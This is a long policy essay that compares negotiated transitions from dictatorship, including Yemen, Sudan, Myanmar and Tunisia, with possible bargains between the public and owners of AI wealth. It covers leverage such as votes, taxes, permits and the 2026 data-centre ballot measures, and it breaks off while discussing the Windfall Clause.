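Linz and Stepan (1996) argue in *The Implications of Prior Regime Type for Transition Paths and Consolidation Tasks* that party leaders can make a pact if they have the organisation and ideological flexibility to form a coalition with their rivals, but that the pact lasts only if their followers also accept its terms. A bargain between the regime's soft-liners and the opposition's moderates also requires the soft-liners to have enough independence from the ruler to negotiate over a long period, and the moderates to have their own organisation and supporters throughout.

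No soft-liner has that independence in what Linz and Stepan call a sultanistic regime, where the ruler treats the state as personal property and officials matter only because the ruler favours them. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) similarly report that juntas usually negotiate their way out of power, while dictators who have concentrated power in their own hands often fight to the end.

Personal dictators have good reason to distrust guarantees. Even when democracy followed, only 36% of those who lost power since 1946 escaped exile, prison and death, compared with 80% of the leaders of party regimes. A party or an officer corps survives the transition and can protect its former leader, but a personal dictator leaves behind no organization that could protect him.

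An AI company whose founder controls most of the votes may have the same weakness in negotiations. Its executives could be sincere soft-liners and still be unable to commit the company to an agreement.

### Do pacts cause democracy?

Pacts might look successful only because people negotiate them in countries that were likely to become democratic anyway. Suppose 100 dictatorships fall, and half of them faced a strong opposition. With or without a pact, a country with a strong opposition becomes democratic 80% of the time, and one with a weak opposition 20% of the time. But strong oppositions are much more likely to get a pact. (The numbers are invented.)

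| | With a pact | Of these, democratic | Without a pact | Of these, democratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong opposition** | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| **Weak opposition** | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| **All countries** | 50 | 34 | 50 | 16 |

Pacts appear to raise the chance of democracy from 32% to 68%, although they make no difference at all in either group.

Iakovlev raises this possibility and does not claim to have ruled it out. Including failed talks removes part of the problem, but the study has no countries where nobody negotiated, so it can't show whether negotiating helped. It weakens one rival explanation, since the countries where unions took part in the talks were not significantly richer than the others. It doesn't rule out another, which is that societies where people organise easily may be better at producing both strong unions and democracy.

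Michael McFaul's study of the former communist countries found that democracy came mostly from one side's victory, but the study includes countries that had no negotiations. McFaul judged the balance of power by the first multiparty elections, held around 1990. If either the communists or their challengers won more than 60%, he counted that side as having a decisive advantage. The table compares this balance with each country's type of regime in 2000.

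| Who had the advantage | Democracies | In between | Dictatorships |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Challengers** | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| **Neither side** | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| **Old regime** | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Only two of the nine evenly balanced countries were democracies ten years later, although earlier scholars had expected an even balance to produce compromise. McFaul argues that when the balance is unclear, each side may think it can win. However, the measure is not entirely independent of the result, because an opposition can win 60% of the vote only in a country that already holds a reasonably fair election.

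How to classify Poland's transition depends on definitions. Iakovlev counts it as a successful pact and McFaul as a victory for the challengers. The round-table agreement of 1989 reserved 35% of the seats in the lower house for the communists and 30% for their allies, and let General Wojciech Jaruzelski become president. Solidarity then won almost every seat it could contest, and these guarantees soon disappeared. The incumbents in Yemen, Sudan and Myanmar still had soldiers, but Poland's communists had lost the Soviet Union's protection and could not defend the guarantees, so breaking the deal made Poland more democratic.

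### Yemen: immunity for a president who stayed

Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, had been in power for 33 years when mass protests and a split in the army threatened his rule in 2011. Neighbouring Gulf states brokered a deal, which he signed that November. He would hand the presidency to his deputy, Abd Rabbuh Mansur Hadi, and the ruling party and the opposition would split the cabinet equally. A two-year transition would follow, with a national dialogue and a new constitution. After the signing, parliament gave Saleh and his associates immunity from prosecution (Al-Monitor, 2013).

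Yemen's transition agreement, reproduced in Al-Bab's *Yemen transition agreement, 2011* (2011), names only two parties, Saleh's coalition and the main opposition coalition. It left out the southern separatists and the Houthis, a rebel movement from the north. According to the PA-X Peace Agreements Database's *Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) Initiative*, neither group had much faith in the process, and both strengthened their hold on their territory to gain bargaining power. Organisers invited both groups to the national dialogue of 2013–14, but by then the established parties had divided the government between themselves.

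Saleh received immunity without having to give up politics. He stayed in Yemen as head of his party, and many soldiers remained loyal to his family even after Hadi removed his relatives from their commands. The Brussels International Center argues that the amnesty left him free to manoeuvre during the transition, although it warns against blaming the failure on any one factor. According to the Sana'a Center's *How Yemen's post-2011 transitional phase ended in war*, the deal also provided for a committee to interpret its terms, but nobody set it up.

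In July 2014 the government sharply raised fuel prices, which gave the Houthis a popular cause. Their fighters took the capital on 21 September. *The Breakdown of the GCC Initiative* (Yadav and Carapico, 2014) describes them occupying the home of a Nobel laureate who had helped lead the 2011 protests. They met little resistance, partly because units loyal to Saleh were now on their side, although he had fought several wars against the Houthis as president. Saudi Arabia and its allies intervened in March 2015. Saleh changed sides again in 2017, and the Houthis killed him within days. The United Nations estimated that the war had caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, mostly from indirect causes such as hunger and disease.

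Salisbury (2016) credits the deal with preventing a major conflict in 2011 but says it left the status quo largely intact. Negotiators facing a civil war might reasonably have accepted that. They could still have demanded more in return for Saleh's immunity, for instance that he leave the country and that he lose the immunity if he or his allies took up arms.

### Sudan: taking turns with generals

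Sudan's generals removed the dictator Omar al-Bashir in April 2019, after four months of protests, and then tried to keep power themselves. In June security forces killed more than 100 people at a protest camp in Khartoum. A general strike and huge marches forced the generals to resume negotiations, and in August they agreed to share power with a civilian coalition for 39 months.

A council of five officers and six civilians would act as head of state. An officer would chair it for the first 21 months and a civilian for the remaining 18. The civilians chose the prime minister, and the generals chose the ministers of defence and the interior. A peace agreement with several rebel groups in October 2020 restarted the transition period, which delayed the civilians' turn to chair the council.

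By the civilians' count, they were due to take over the chair of Sudan's Sovereignty Council from the army in November 2021. On 25 October, the army arrested the prime minister and dissolved the council. The officers had held the chair for their full turn and longer, and the civilians never held it. In Przeworski's theory, taking turns can keep the peace only if each side can make the other regret refusing to step down. The generals also had reason to fear the handover, because a civilian chair might have reopened questions about the killings in Khartoum and the army's many businesses.

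The coup united two armed forces that did not trust each other, the regular army and a paramilitary group called the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). A new plan to restore civilian rule, signed in December 2022, would have merged them. The army wanted to finish the merger within two years, but the RSF wanted ten, since it would lose its independence once merged. They went to war in April 2023, and by early 2025 the fighting had driven about 12 million people from their homes. The civilians had treated the two forces as a single party to the deal. A government could make a similar mistake by negotiating with AI companies as a single bloc if one term of the agreement, such as pooling their computing power, threatened one company's position against the others.

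Sudan also complicates the case for relying on unions. The Sudanese Professionals Association, an alliance of unofficial unions, had led the protests and helped to negotiate the deal. It could threaten the generals, but it was only a few years old, because Bashir's government had controlled the official unions. It split in 2020. Iakovlev notes that new unions may lack the discipline of established ones, although no new unions took part in the 45 attempts. The split in Sudan fits this suggestion, but even a stronger union might not have stopped the coup.

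### Myanmar: guarantees strong enough for a coup

The army had ruled Myanmar since 1962. In *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, Fearon and Francois (2026) think the army's leaders planned the country's political opening step by step, without an uprising forcing them to act. The leaders wanted an end to sanctions, more foreign investment and less dependence on China.

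Myanmar's generals introduced a constitution in 2008 that reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the military. This let the military block any constitutional amendment, since amendments needed more than three-quarters of the votes. The army also kept the ministries of defence, home affairs and border affairs, and a rule about foreign relatives stopped the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi from becoming president. The opposition had not negotiated these terms, so they were closer to an imposition than a pact. Her party, the National League for Democracy (NLD), boycotted the first election in 2010 but accepted the arrangement in practice by contesting by-elections in 2012.

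Fearon and Francois argue that written guarantees like these can't protect outgoing rulers on their own. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor can't trust the elite's promises. Here the elite can't trust the opposition's. Suppose dictatorship is worth 60 a year to the generals. Once they have left office, a coup would succeed only three times in four, so the option of staging one is worth 45. An elected government that controls all public money can therefore cut the generals' income to 45 without provoking them. The generals foresee this and never leave, even if democracy would bring in enough aid and trade to make both sides better off. (The figures are invented.)

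The generals will leave if they keep direct control of enough income, because the government would then have to start a fight to take it. Myanmar's army had three such sources:

- **The administration.** The home ministry ran local government throughout the country, so the army could obstruct policies it disliked.
- **Natural resources.** Military-connected companies and some armed groups controlled the jade trade. The campaign group Global Witness estimated that it was worth $31 billion in 2014, about half the size of the official economy.
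- **Business.** Two military conglomerates dominated the sectors that foreign investors wanted to enter. An economic adviser to Suu Kyi guessed that the military controlled perhaps a fifth of the economy.

The NLD won the 2015 election easily and immediately tested the written guarantees. It created the post of State Counsellor, above the president, on the advice of the constitutional lawyer Ko Ni, and gave it to Suu Kyi. The army hinted at a coup but accepted the change. Ko Ni was reportedly drafting a new constitution when a gunman murdered him in January 2017. In 2020 the NLD proposed 114 amendments to reduce the army's role, and the military's legislators blocked them all. The NLD did not try to seize the jade mines or the conglomerates, much as the theory would predict.

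Myanmar's army staged a coup anyway, on 1 February 2021. Fearon and Francois do not think the NLD had pushed too hard. The NLD government had been rather disappointing, yet it won the November 2020 election by an even larger margin than before, including in areas where many soldiers lived. In their model, a strong sign that democracy is becoming permanent can provoke a coup, because the army expects its chances to get worse. Personal motives may also have mattered, since commander-in-chief Min Aung Hlaing was due to retire within months.

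Myanmar's constitution gave the army a route to power. It let the president hand control of the state to the commander-in-chief in an emergency, and it let the military's members of parliament nominate a vice-president. Soldiers detained the president, and the military's vice-president took over and signed the order giving the commander-in-chief control. Civil war followed. When the regime held elections in December 2025 and January 2026, it controlled less than half of the country and banned the opposition parties.

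With weaker guarantees, the generals might never have allowed the 2015 election, but the guarantees that persuaded them also let them reverse it. The more dangerous ones were control of the police and the emergency clause, which mainly helped the generals end democracy, whereas money from the conglomerates gave them a reason to tolerate it. In an AI settlement, a promise not to confiscate the owners' shares would be like the conglomerate money. Letting the same owners run the system that collects taxes or pays out dividends would be more like control of the police, because it could help them end the settlement.

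### Tunisia: a bargain that both sides kept

Tunisia's settlement did better than the other three. The Islamist party Ennahda led the government after the 2011 revolution. In 2013 gunmen murdered two left-wing politicians, opposition members walked out of the assembly writing a constitution, and large crowds demanded the government's resignation.

The trade union confederation UGTT stepped in, together with the employers' federation, the lawyers' association and a human rights group. The UGTT, founded in 1946, had hundreds of thousands of members and had already shown that year that it could stop the country with a general strike. It persuaded the parties to sign a timetable in October 2013. Under it, Ennahda would hand over power to a government of non-party experts, and in return the assembly would finish the constitution and set up a commission to run elections.

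Both sides did what they had promised, though later than planned. The assembly approved the constitution in January 2014 by 200 votes out of 216, and Ennahda left office days later. It lost the next election and accepted the result. The four organisations won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2015. Tunisia's transition is probably the best example of Iakovlev's argument, because the UGTT could threaten both sides and both expected it to survive.

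Tunisia's economy did not recover. Growth averaged less than 2% a year between 2011 and 2019, and unemployment stayed around 15% or higher. Ennahda and its main rival had formed a coalition, so voters who blamed the government had no large opposition party to turn to. In 2019 they elected Kais Saied, a law professor with no party, by almost three to one. On 25 July 2021, after the pandemic had made conditions worse, Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. Soldiers blocked its gates, and many Tunisians celebrated in the streets.

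Saied claimed to be using the constitution's emergency powers. The constitution required parliament to remain in session during an emergency and allowed a constitutional court to decide after 30 days whether the emergency should continue. But that court did not exist, because the parties, which should have created it by 2015, could not agree on its judges. The UGTT cautiously supported Saied at first. He went on to rule by decree, and in 2022 he replaced the constitution after a referendum in which fewer than a third of voters took part.

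Iakovlev's study correctly counts Tunisia as a success under its three-year test. But that test can't show whether the conditions for reaching a deal also sustain it in its eighth year, when the crisis is long over and someone who never signed the deal is in charge.

### Which causes mattered most?

The collapses had five main causes, in different combinations:

| | Yemen | Sudan | Myanmar | Tunisia |
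|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Excluded groups** | Houthis and southern separatists | Some rebels and many local protest committees | Ethnic armed groups | None of the main parties |
| **Armed parties that kept their arms** | Saleh's loyalists | Army and RSF | Army | None |
| **Guarantees that protected the power to break the deal** | Immunity without conditions | Officers' control of their own forces | Police and emergency powers | None |
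| **Unmet economic expectations** | Fuel price rise | Inflation of about 360% in 2021 | Some, but voters stayed loyal | Slow growth and unemployment |
| **No enforcer** | No committee to interpret the deal | No parliament or constitutional court | No court with power over the army | No constitutional court |

A list of problems drawn only from failures has the same weakness as the early studies of successful pacts, since several settlements that lasted had those problems too. Spain's unemployment kept rising for years after the Moncloa Pacts, but its democracy survived. Economic disappointment seems most dangerous when every large party shares the blame. In 1982 Spanish voters could punish the governing party by electing the Socialists, while Tunisia's coalition left voters no such option.

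Excluding a group does not by itself ruin a settlement. Venezuela's settlement lasted for decades after it excluded the Communists. Excluded groups did the most damage in Yemen, where they had fighters and territory and found an ally inside the old regime. Excluding people who lack such power may be less risky for a deal, but it is no fairer to them.

Chile is the most useful comparison for Myanmar. Chile's generals also kept their weapons, vetoes and a protected income, yet they never retook power. One difference is that the Chilean right regularly won almost half the seats in the lower house, so people who had supported the dictatorship could protect their interests through elections. Myanmar's military party had no such prospect after 2020. Armed incumbents are probably less likely to break a deal if their side can still win something under it.

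The need for an enforcer is the hardest of these conditions to judge. No court could have stopped the armies of Sudan or Myanmar. The court Tunisia never set up might have made a difference, because Saied relied on a legal argument and officials willing to accept it. The parties delayed the court because each wanted sympathetic judges, and their dispute became harder to resolve once the crisis had passed and nobody was pressing them. Negotiators over AI wealth would have the same dispute about who audits the companies and rules on missed payments. They would be wise to appoint those people before the agreement takes effect, while both sides still want something from each other.

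## How would bargaining over AI wealth differ from the historical cases?

In the settlements that held, each side usually still needed the other after signing. Spanish employers needed workers, and South Africa's new government needed the old officials. AI may remove much of that mutual need. Some of the differences between AI and the historical cases only make past pacts a poorer guide, but others reverse their lessons, because this time the public may be the side losing strength.

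### The public already has the vote

In a pacted transition, rulers who held nearly all the power gave some of it to people who had very little. Citizens of a democracy, by contrast, already choose their government, but they could lose the economic power that makes governments and companies respond to them between elections.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without any machine rebelling. People influence institutions partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on them. Companies need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it, but it would fade if AI took over the work. Companies that profited from replacing people could also spend some of the profit lobbying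 for laws that made it easier to replace more.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues consider, people live well on dividends or benefits but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the harsher one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. A deal that shared only income could prevent the harsher outcome but not the milder one. Both outcomes depend on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share.

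The best reply is that already having the vote is a large advantage. The opposition in Chile and South Africa had to accept guarantees for the old rulers to get free elections, whereas voters who already have free elections don't need to offer AI owners anything comparable. Research on oil is also fairly encouraging. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states which were already quite democratic did not.

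This difference gives the public in an AI economy more reason to want guarantees that are hard to amend, which outgoing rulers wanted in the historical cases. The public can still elect the people who would write those guarantees.

### When owners stop needing workers

In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, which examines how technology affects democracy, Boix (2023) argues that democracy and capitalism were most compatible when business needed a large, fairly skilled workforce.

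| Period | Workers that industry needed most | What happened to incomes | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First industrial revolution** | Unskilled | Labour's share of British income fell from about 60% in 1800 to 45% by 1845 | Elites refused universal suffrage |
| **Mass production in the twentieth century** | Semi-skilled and skilled | Wages rose with productivity and inequality fell | Universal suffrage and capitalism coexisted |
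| **Computers, from about 1980** | Highly skilled | American productivity doubled between 1975 and 2016 while median earnings stayed flat | Trust in politicians fell and populist parties grew |

During the middle period, employers benefited from public schools and health care because they needed healthy workers who could read a machine's instructions. AI companies that employ few people would have less reason to support such spending, and Boix thinks they might resist it. But he thinks the outcome also depends on politics. Elected politicians have a strong incentive to respond when most voters are losing out, whether by retraining workers or by blocking the technology, and he considers a breakdown of democracy in rich countries unlikely.

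Governments once needed ordinary people as soldiers too. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why elites shared power and notes that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around the time of major wars. Leaders could raise huge armies more easily if they offered political rights in return. A government that fights with drones would have less need to offer those rights.

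Drago and Laine, who draw the bleakest conclusion, compare a future AI economy to a rentier state, one that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing its citizens' work. Such a state earns little by educating people, so it may neglect education. Drago and Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse" and expect it to be worse, because an oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries, and its rulers know the oil will eventually run out.

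Their own evidence is more mixed than this suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person in yearly resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept one autocrat in power since the 1970s. Neither ruler depended much on his people's labour, but Oman's built a working health service. Deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, compared with a fall from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

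Drago and Laine take this comparison from political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers' policies reflect how they judge the threats to their survival. Oman's sultan, for example, fought a rebellion in Dhofar province until the mid-1970s. People who can endanger a ruler may still get something from the state even if it doesn't need their work. If so, losing the ability to strike matters somewhat less than the intelligence curse implies, and losing every other way to threaten the ruler matters more.

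Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average developed country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A government's revenue sources would be a useful warning sign but not a reliable one. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, about the same share as Norway gets from oil, yet the two countries treat their citizens very differently. Norway already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil.

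### Would rich countries keep paying people they did not need?

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) is the most direct reply to the intelligence curse. Trammell and Ho, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, point out that nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour is not considered very valuable, including disabled people and especially the elderly. They see no law of nature that would stop such payments from continuing indefinitely.

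They also explain why the rich might keep paying. When one rich person cheats on their taxes today, the others in effect punish the cheat, because their own taxes fund the courts and inspectors, so each keeps paying to avoid the same punishment. This arrangement doesn't require the people who receive the money to work.

But pensioners are imperfect evidence. They paid in during their working lives, they vote in large numbers, and the workers who support them expect to be old one day. Owners supporting a jobless majority would not expect to join it. People who have been too disabled to work since birth are a better test, because they have never paid in and are too few to decide elections. Rich countries support them too, though often not generously. Their case shows that compassion and law can sustain payments without any economic return, at least when the group is small and supporting it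 costs little.

Supporting everyone might also become cheap. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's income is 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40. The owners could not replace those wages even by giving up all their income. If AI then raises the country's income to 600 and all of it goes to owners, replacing the lost 60 would take only 10% of it. Boix similarly argues that people mind losing a given amount less when they are richer, so extra wealth from AI could make redistribution less contentious. But governments sometimes cut payments they can afford, as Alaska's did with its dividend.

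Trammell and Ho understand why some people want a firmer guarantee than a habit among the wealthy. They observe that, by the same reasoning, robot owners could support everyone through charity alone if each refused to deal with any owner who did not give. But one shock or private renegotiation could end that arrangement, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

At the other extreme, they imagine giving every citizen some valuable equipment with a "kill switch", so that people could turn off machines much as workers withdraw their labour in a strike. They offer this mainly to illustrate what firm control over capital would look like, and they acknowledge the immense risks of making vital infrastructure easy to destroy. The switches would at least let the weaker side punish a broken deal, but only if neither the company nor the government could disconnect them.

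Even if the payments continued, they could leave citizens dependent on the state. Governments now depend on taxpayers, but that would reverse if most people lived on state payments. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the state would then have economic leverage over its citizens. A government could, for example, delay payments to people who joined a protest. A dividend that every citizen receives automatically would be harder to misuse than one that officials can grant or refuse.

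Payments would probably continue in rich democracies as long as elections decided who governed. It is less certain that elections would keep that power for generations after most people had stopped working, and no country has tested this.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Officers turned against the ruler in Venezuela in 1958, in Yemen in 2011 and in Sudan in 2019. Such defections have often decided whether a dictator negotiates. Kulveit and colleagues explain that a government risks a coup if it badly mistreats the population its soldiers come from, and that individual soldiers and police can refuse orders. Automated weapons would weaken both restraints. Better surveillance might also let a state stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter.

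Von Knebel offers two reasons for doubt. First, fear of an armed public probably did not drive the rise of democracy, since countries where many people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. This argument is weaker than it seems, because gun ownership is a poor measure of unrest. The Swing rioters of 1830 mostly burned haystacks and broke machines, yet they still influenced voters. Second, autonomous weapons may spread to groups outside the state within twenty years. That could restore some of the public's power to threaten its rulers, but it would be undesirable because it would also arm terrorists.

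More reassuringly, AI owners do not command armies. In a democracy the elected government does, so owners could use force against the public only with its help. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) fears that they might get it. The paper describes a possible future in which governments worried about national security turn the largest AI companies into partnerships with the state, which would ally the owners who owe the public money with the officials who control the weapons.

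Many Latin American pacts had to persuade soldiers to go back to their barracks. Automated forces differ because they have no interests of their own that an amnesty or a pension could satisfy, so the important question is who may give them orders. Legislatures would do better to settle that before such forces exist than to negotiate afterwards with whoever controls them.

### Too fast to negotiate and too uncertain to price

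Spain's parties agreed on the Moncloa Pacts in less than three weeks, while South Africa took about four years to get from the start of talks to an election. Negotiators in both countries knew roughly what they were dividing, which was wages and taxes in Spain and offices, jobs and land in South Africa.

Nobody knows how much AI wealth there will be or when it will arrive. Boix writes that the transformation could be ten years away or a hundred. The researcher Matthew Barnett, whose estimates Drago and Laine quote, puts the chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to live on at one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125.

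If change comes quickly, negotiators may not keep up. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers must meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions for people, but face few equivalent costs for AI systems. Until legislators change the rules, employers therefore have a reason to automate even when a machine is no better than a person. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would shrink the skilled workforce and weaken its bargaining power before any machine had replaced it.

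Uncertainty also makes some agreements easier, as with the early deals between rivals who don't yet know which of them will win. Carvalho urges governments to act now, before special interests become entrenched and while people don't know whether they will be among the winners.

An early deal could make the amount depend on what happens later, as the revision clause in the Moncloa Pacts depended on prices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that workers receive 60% of national income today, and a law raises the tax on AI profits by three percentage points for every five points that this share falls. If the share fell to 40%, the tax would be 12 points higher. If it never fell, owners would pay nothing extra. Owners who say that AI will create as many jobs as it destroys should expect this promise to cost them little, so their response would show how much they believe their own forecast.

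### No one can sign for the owners

A junta could order its officers back to barracks, but no one can commit AI companies as a group to sharing their wealth. A company that gave away a tenth of its profits would have less to spend on chips and research than a rival that gave nothing. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar pressure to loosen human control, since companies that insist on close oversight risk losing to those that hand more decisions to machines. Drago and Laine extend the argument to countries, saying that a state that taxed its AI companies to fund a universal basic income might fall behind one that did not.

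A legislature can tax all companies at once without their agreement. An owner whose only objection to sharing is that competitors would not do the same should prefer a law to a voluntary pledge. Competition may help the public, because some owners will gain from rules that hurt others, as Swedish exporters did from central bargaining. Competition among owners therefore weakens the comparison with pacts but does not make sharing less likely. It suggests that ordinary legislation would work better than a grand agreement.

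Tax competition between countries is harder to solve because no legislature governs them all. It matters more for taxes on profits that a company can move than for taxes on sales within a country, which the company must pay wherever it is based.

Companies that cannot make joint promises can still oppose a law together. During the 2026 midterm elections, the main funders of Leading the Future, a political committee aligned with the AI industry, included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir.

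Carvalho worries about the opposite possibility, that competition will end and leave a few companies dominant. A country that relied on their systems would be vulnerable if they cut off access, which would amount to a strike by owners. A dominant company could more easily make a binding promise because it would have no rival to fear, but it would be much harder for a government to punish the company for breaking that promise. Carvalho therefore wants competition authorities to limit how much of the economy a company controls instead of looking mainly at whether consumers get a good deal.

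### Owners in two countries, losses in many

The parties to the historical pacts generally lived in the same country and would have to keep living under the same laws. With AI, the owners may be in one country and many of the losers in another. Carvalho expects ownership to be centred on the United States and China. Boix thinks emerging economies have more to lose than rich ones. Many of them industrialised by offering cheap labour, and if robots replace that labour, companies can move production closer to their customers. Fewer of these countries are democracies, so their leaders will also face less pressure to protect the losers.

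Boix's main remedy is generous but gradual migration from poor countries to rich ones, which he describes as perhaps "the only redistributive tool in our hands" for people in the South. But migration may fail them when they need it most. Drago and Laine argue that rich countries admit immigrants mainly because their work is valuable. If machines did the work, that reason would disappear, and few governments would extend a basic income to non-citizens. Drago and Laine fear something like a caste system based on country of birth.

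A few countries outside the United States and China have something to bargain with. Carvalho wrote in January 2025 that one Taiwanese company made 92% of the world's most advanced processors, and one Dutch company made all the equipment for printing them by the most advanced method. Most poor countries have nothing comparable. They could tax or restrict AI services, but their own businesses would bear much of the cost. They could also buy shares in AI companies. Trammell and Ho note that shares pay dividends wherever the company moves, but only a country with money to spare can buy many.

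The comparison with pacts is weakest when it comes to people outside the country that holds the wealth. The transitions in Spain and South Africa increased the number of people who counted as citizens or voters, but neither case shows how outsiders could win a share of a country's wealth.

### What the public can still withhold

Strikes are only one way to make owners bargain, and others will survive even if machines take over most work.

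| Source of leverage | What it can do to owners | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| **Votes** | Elect legislators and regulators who will restrain them | Campaign money, and governments that depend on AI revenue |
| **Taxes** | Take a share of profits or end existing tax breaks | Companies moving profits abroad |
| **Courts** | Award damages and enforce what owners have agreed to | Slow cases, and laws too complex for people to use |
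| **Permits** | Deny them land and electricity for data centres | Another place that says yes |

On 3 November 2026, American voters used their power over permits on a large scale. They voted on 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict the construction of data centres (CNBC count, cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026) and won only in Harwood, North Dakota (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026). Citizens' petitions had started more than half of the measures, and 77% of voters overall voted against the data centres.

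*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) gives a slightly different count of thirteen states. In Ohio, ten cities and villages voted on charter amendments backed by the campaign group Conserve Ohio. All ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote.

*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control as the voters' concerns, but some complaints were about who benefits. An organiser in El Paso, Texas, told Ruddock that rural voters had watched politicians close schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. Texas exempts data centres from its sales tax, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, and the state's newly elected senator wants to end the exemption. Withdrawing a subsidy is probably the easiest form of sharing to start with, because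 it takes nothing the owners earned from customers.

A ban, however, leaves companies and a city little to negotiate. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, permanently prohibited data centres by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Only another public vote can lift the ban. The city avoided the drawbacks of a data centre but gained nothing else. In November, Janesville, Wisconsin, voted on a more flexible rule. According to Ballotpedia, the measure would require voters' approval for any project costing more than $450 million on undeveloped parts of a former car factory site, where a developer had proposed an $8 billion campus. Under a rule like that, a developer has to offer residents something they want.

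The most a town can demand depends on how easily the company can go elsewhere. In a made-up example, a data centre would earn $2 billion over its lifetime, and moving it to the next-best town would cost $50 million. The first town can ask for up to $50 million, however profitable the project is. If the whole state bargained together and moving to another state cost $400 million, the state could ask for up to that amount. If forty towns each refuse a data centre separately, they may mainly help a forty-first town get it cheaply.

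State governments may therefore matter more than the towns. Ruddock reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in construction. In Georgia, Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates electricity companies, for the first time since 1996, after data centres' effect on bills became a concern. Ruddock cautions that statewide races are rarely decided by a single issue, and a promise to pause construction is not yet law.

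Boix cites figures showing that the richest 0.01% of American households provided 10–15% of contributions to federal campaigns until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012. Yet the network around Leading the Future spent millions on elections in 2026 and achieved little, according to Ruddock. Voters have strong opinions about data centres next to their homes. Political spending may have more effect on questions they follow less closely, such as how the law defines a company's taxable profit.

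Elected officials can also demand information. Stanciuc quotes Senator Ed Markey's warning that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Such subpoenas could help the public find out how much AI companies earn and where they book their profits. The public would need this information to enforce any share.

Unlike votes, permits lose much of their bargaining power over time. Companies need them most while they are still building, and once they have enough sites, refusing them one more will do them little harm. A finished data centre can't move, so a government can still tax it, but a town that has already approved it can no longer threaten to withhold approval. Towns and states that want a continuing share of the income should make that share a condition of the permit.

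## How do the current offers to share AI wealth measure up as bargains?

A town can ask for something in return for a building permit, but it can't change who owns the AI companies. Several larger proposals appeared in 2026, though none has become law. OpenAI proposed a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI, and then discussed handing the American government 5% of the company. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested new taxes on businesses like his own. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, introduced a bill to take half the shares of every large AI company.

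The historical settlements suggest five tests for such offers:

1. What do owners give up, and could they take it back?
2. What do they get in return?
3. Who can enforce the terms?
4. What triggers payment?
5. Would the arrangement survive a change of government?

Trammell and Ho provide a useful way to sort the proposals, by how much control citizens would have over the companies and machines that generate the income.

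| Arrangement | What citizens control | Nearest current proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Philanthropy** | Nothing | The Windfall Clause and founders' pledges |
| **Universal basic income** | Their votes for politicians who tax and regulate companies | Amodei's taxes |
| **Sovereign wealth fund** | The same, plus the state's votes as a shareholder | OpenAI's 5% stake and Sanders's bill |
| **Universal basic capital** | Shares of their own | The "universal capital accounts" that Amodei mentions |
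| **Basic capital with switches** | The power to turn off machines they own | None |

The order is approximate. Trammell and Ho note that a public fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say than they would have as millions of small shareholders acting separately.

### Promises to give money away

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. Well before it became extremely rich, an AI company would sign a contract to give away part of any profits that reached a noticeable share of world output. In their illustrative schedule, the company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with profits of $150 billion would owe $500 million, and one with profits of $2 trillion would owe $209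 billion.

Signing would cost an owner almost nothing today and might win the company some goodwill from governments and its own staff. Even so, no leading AI company is known to have signed, which is discouraging.

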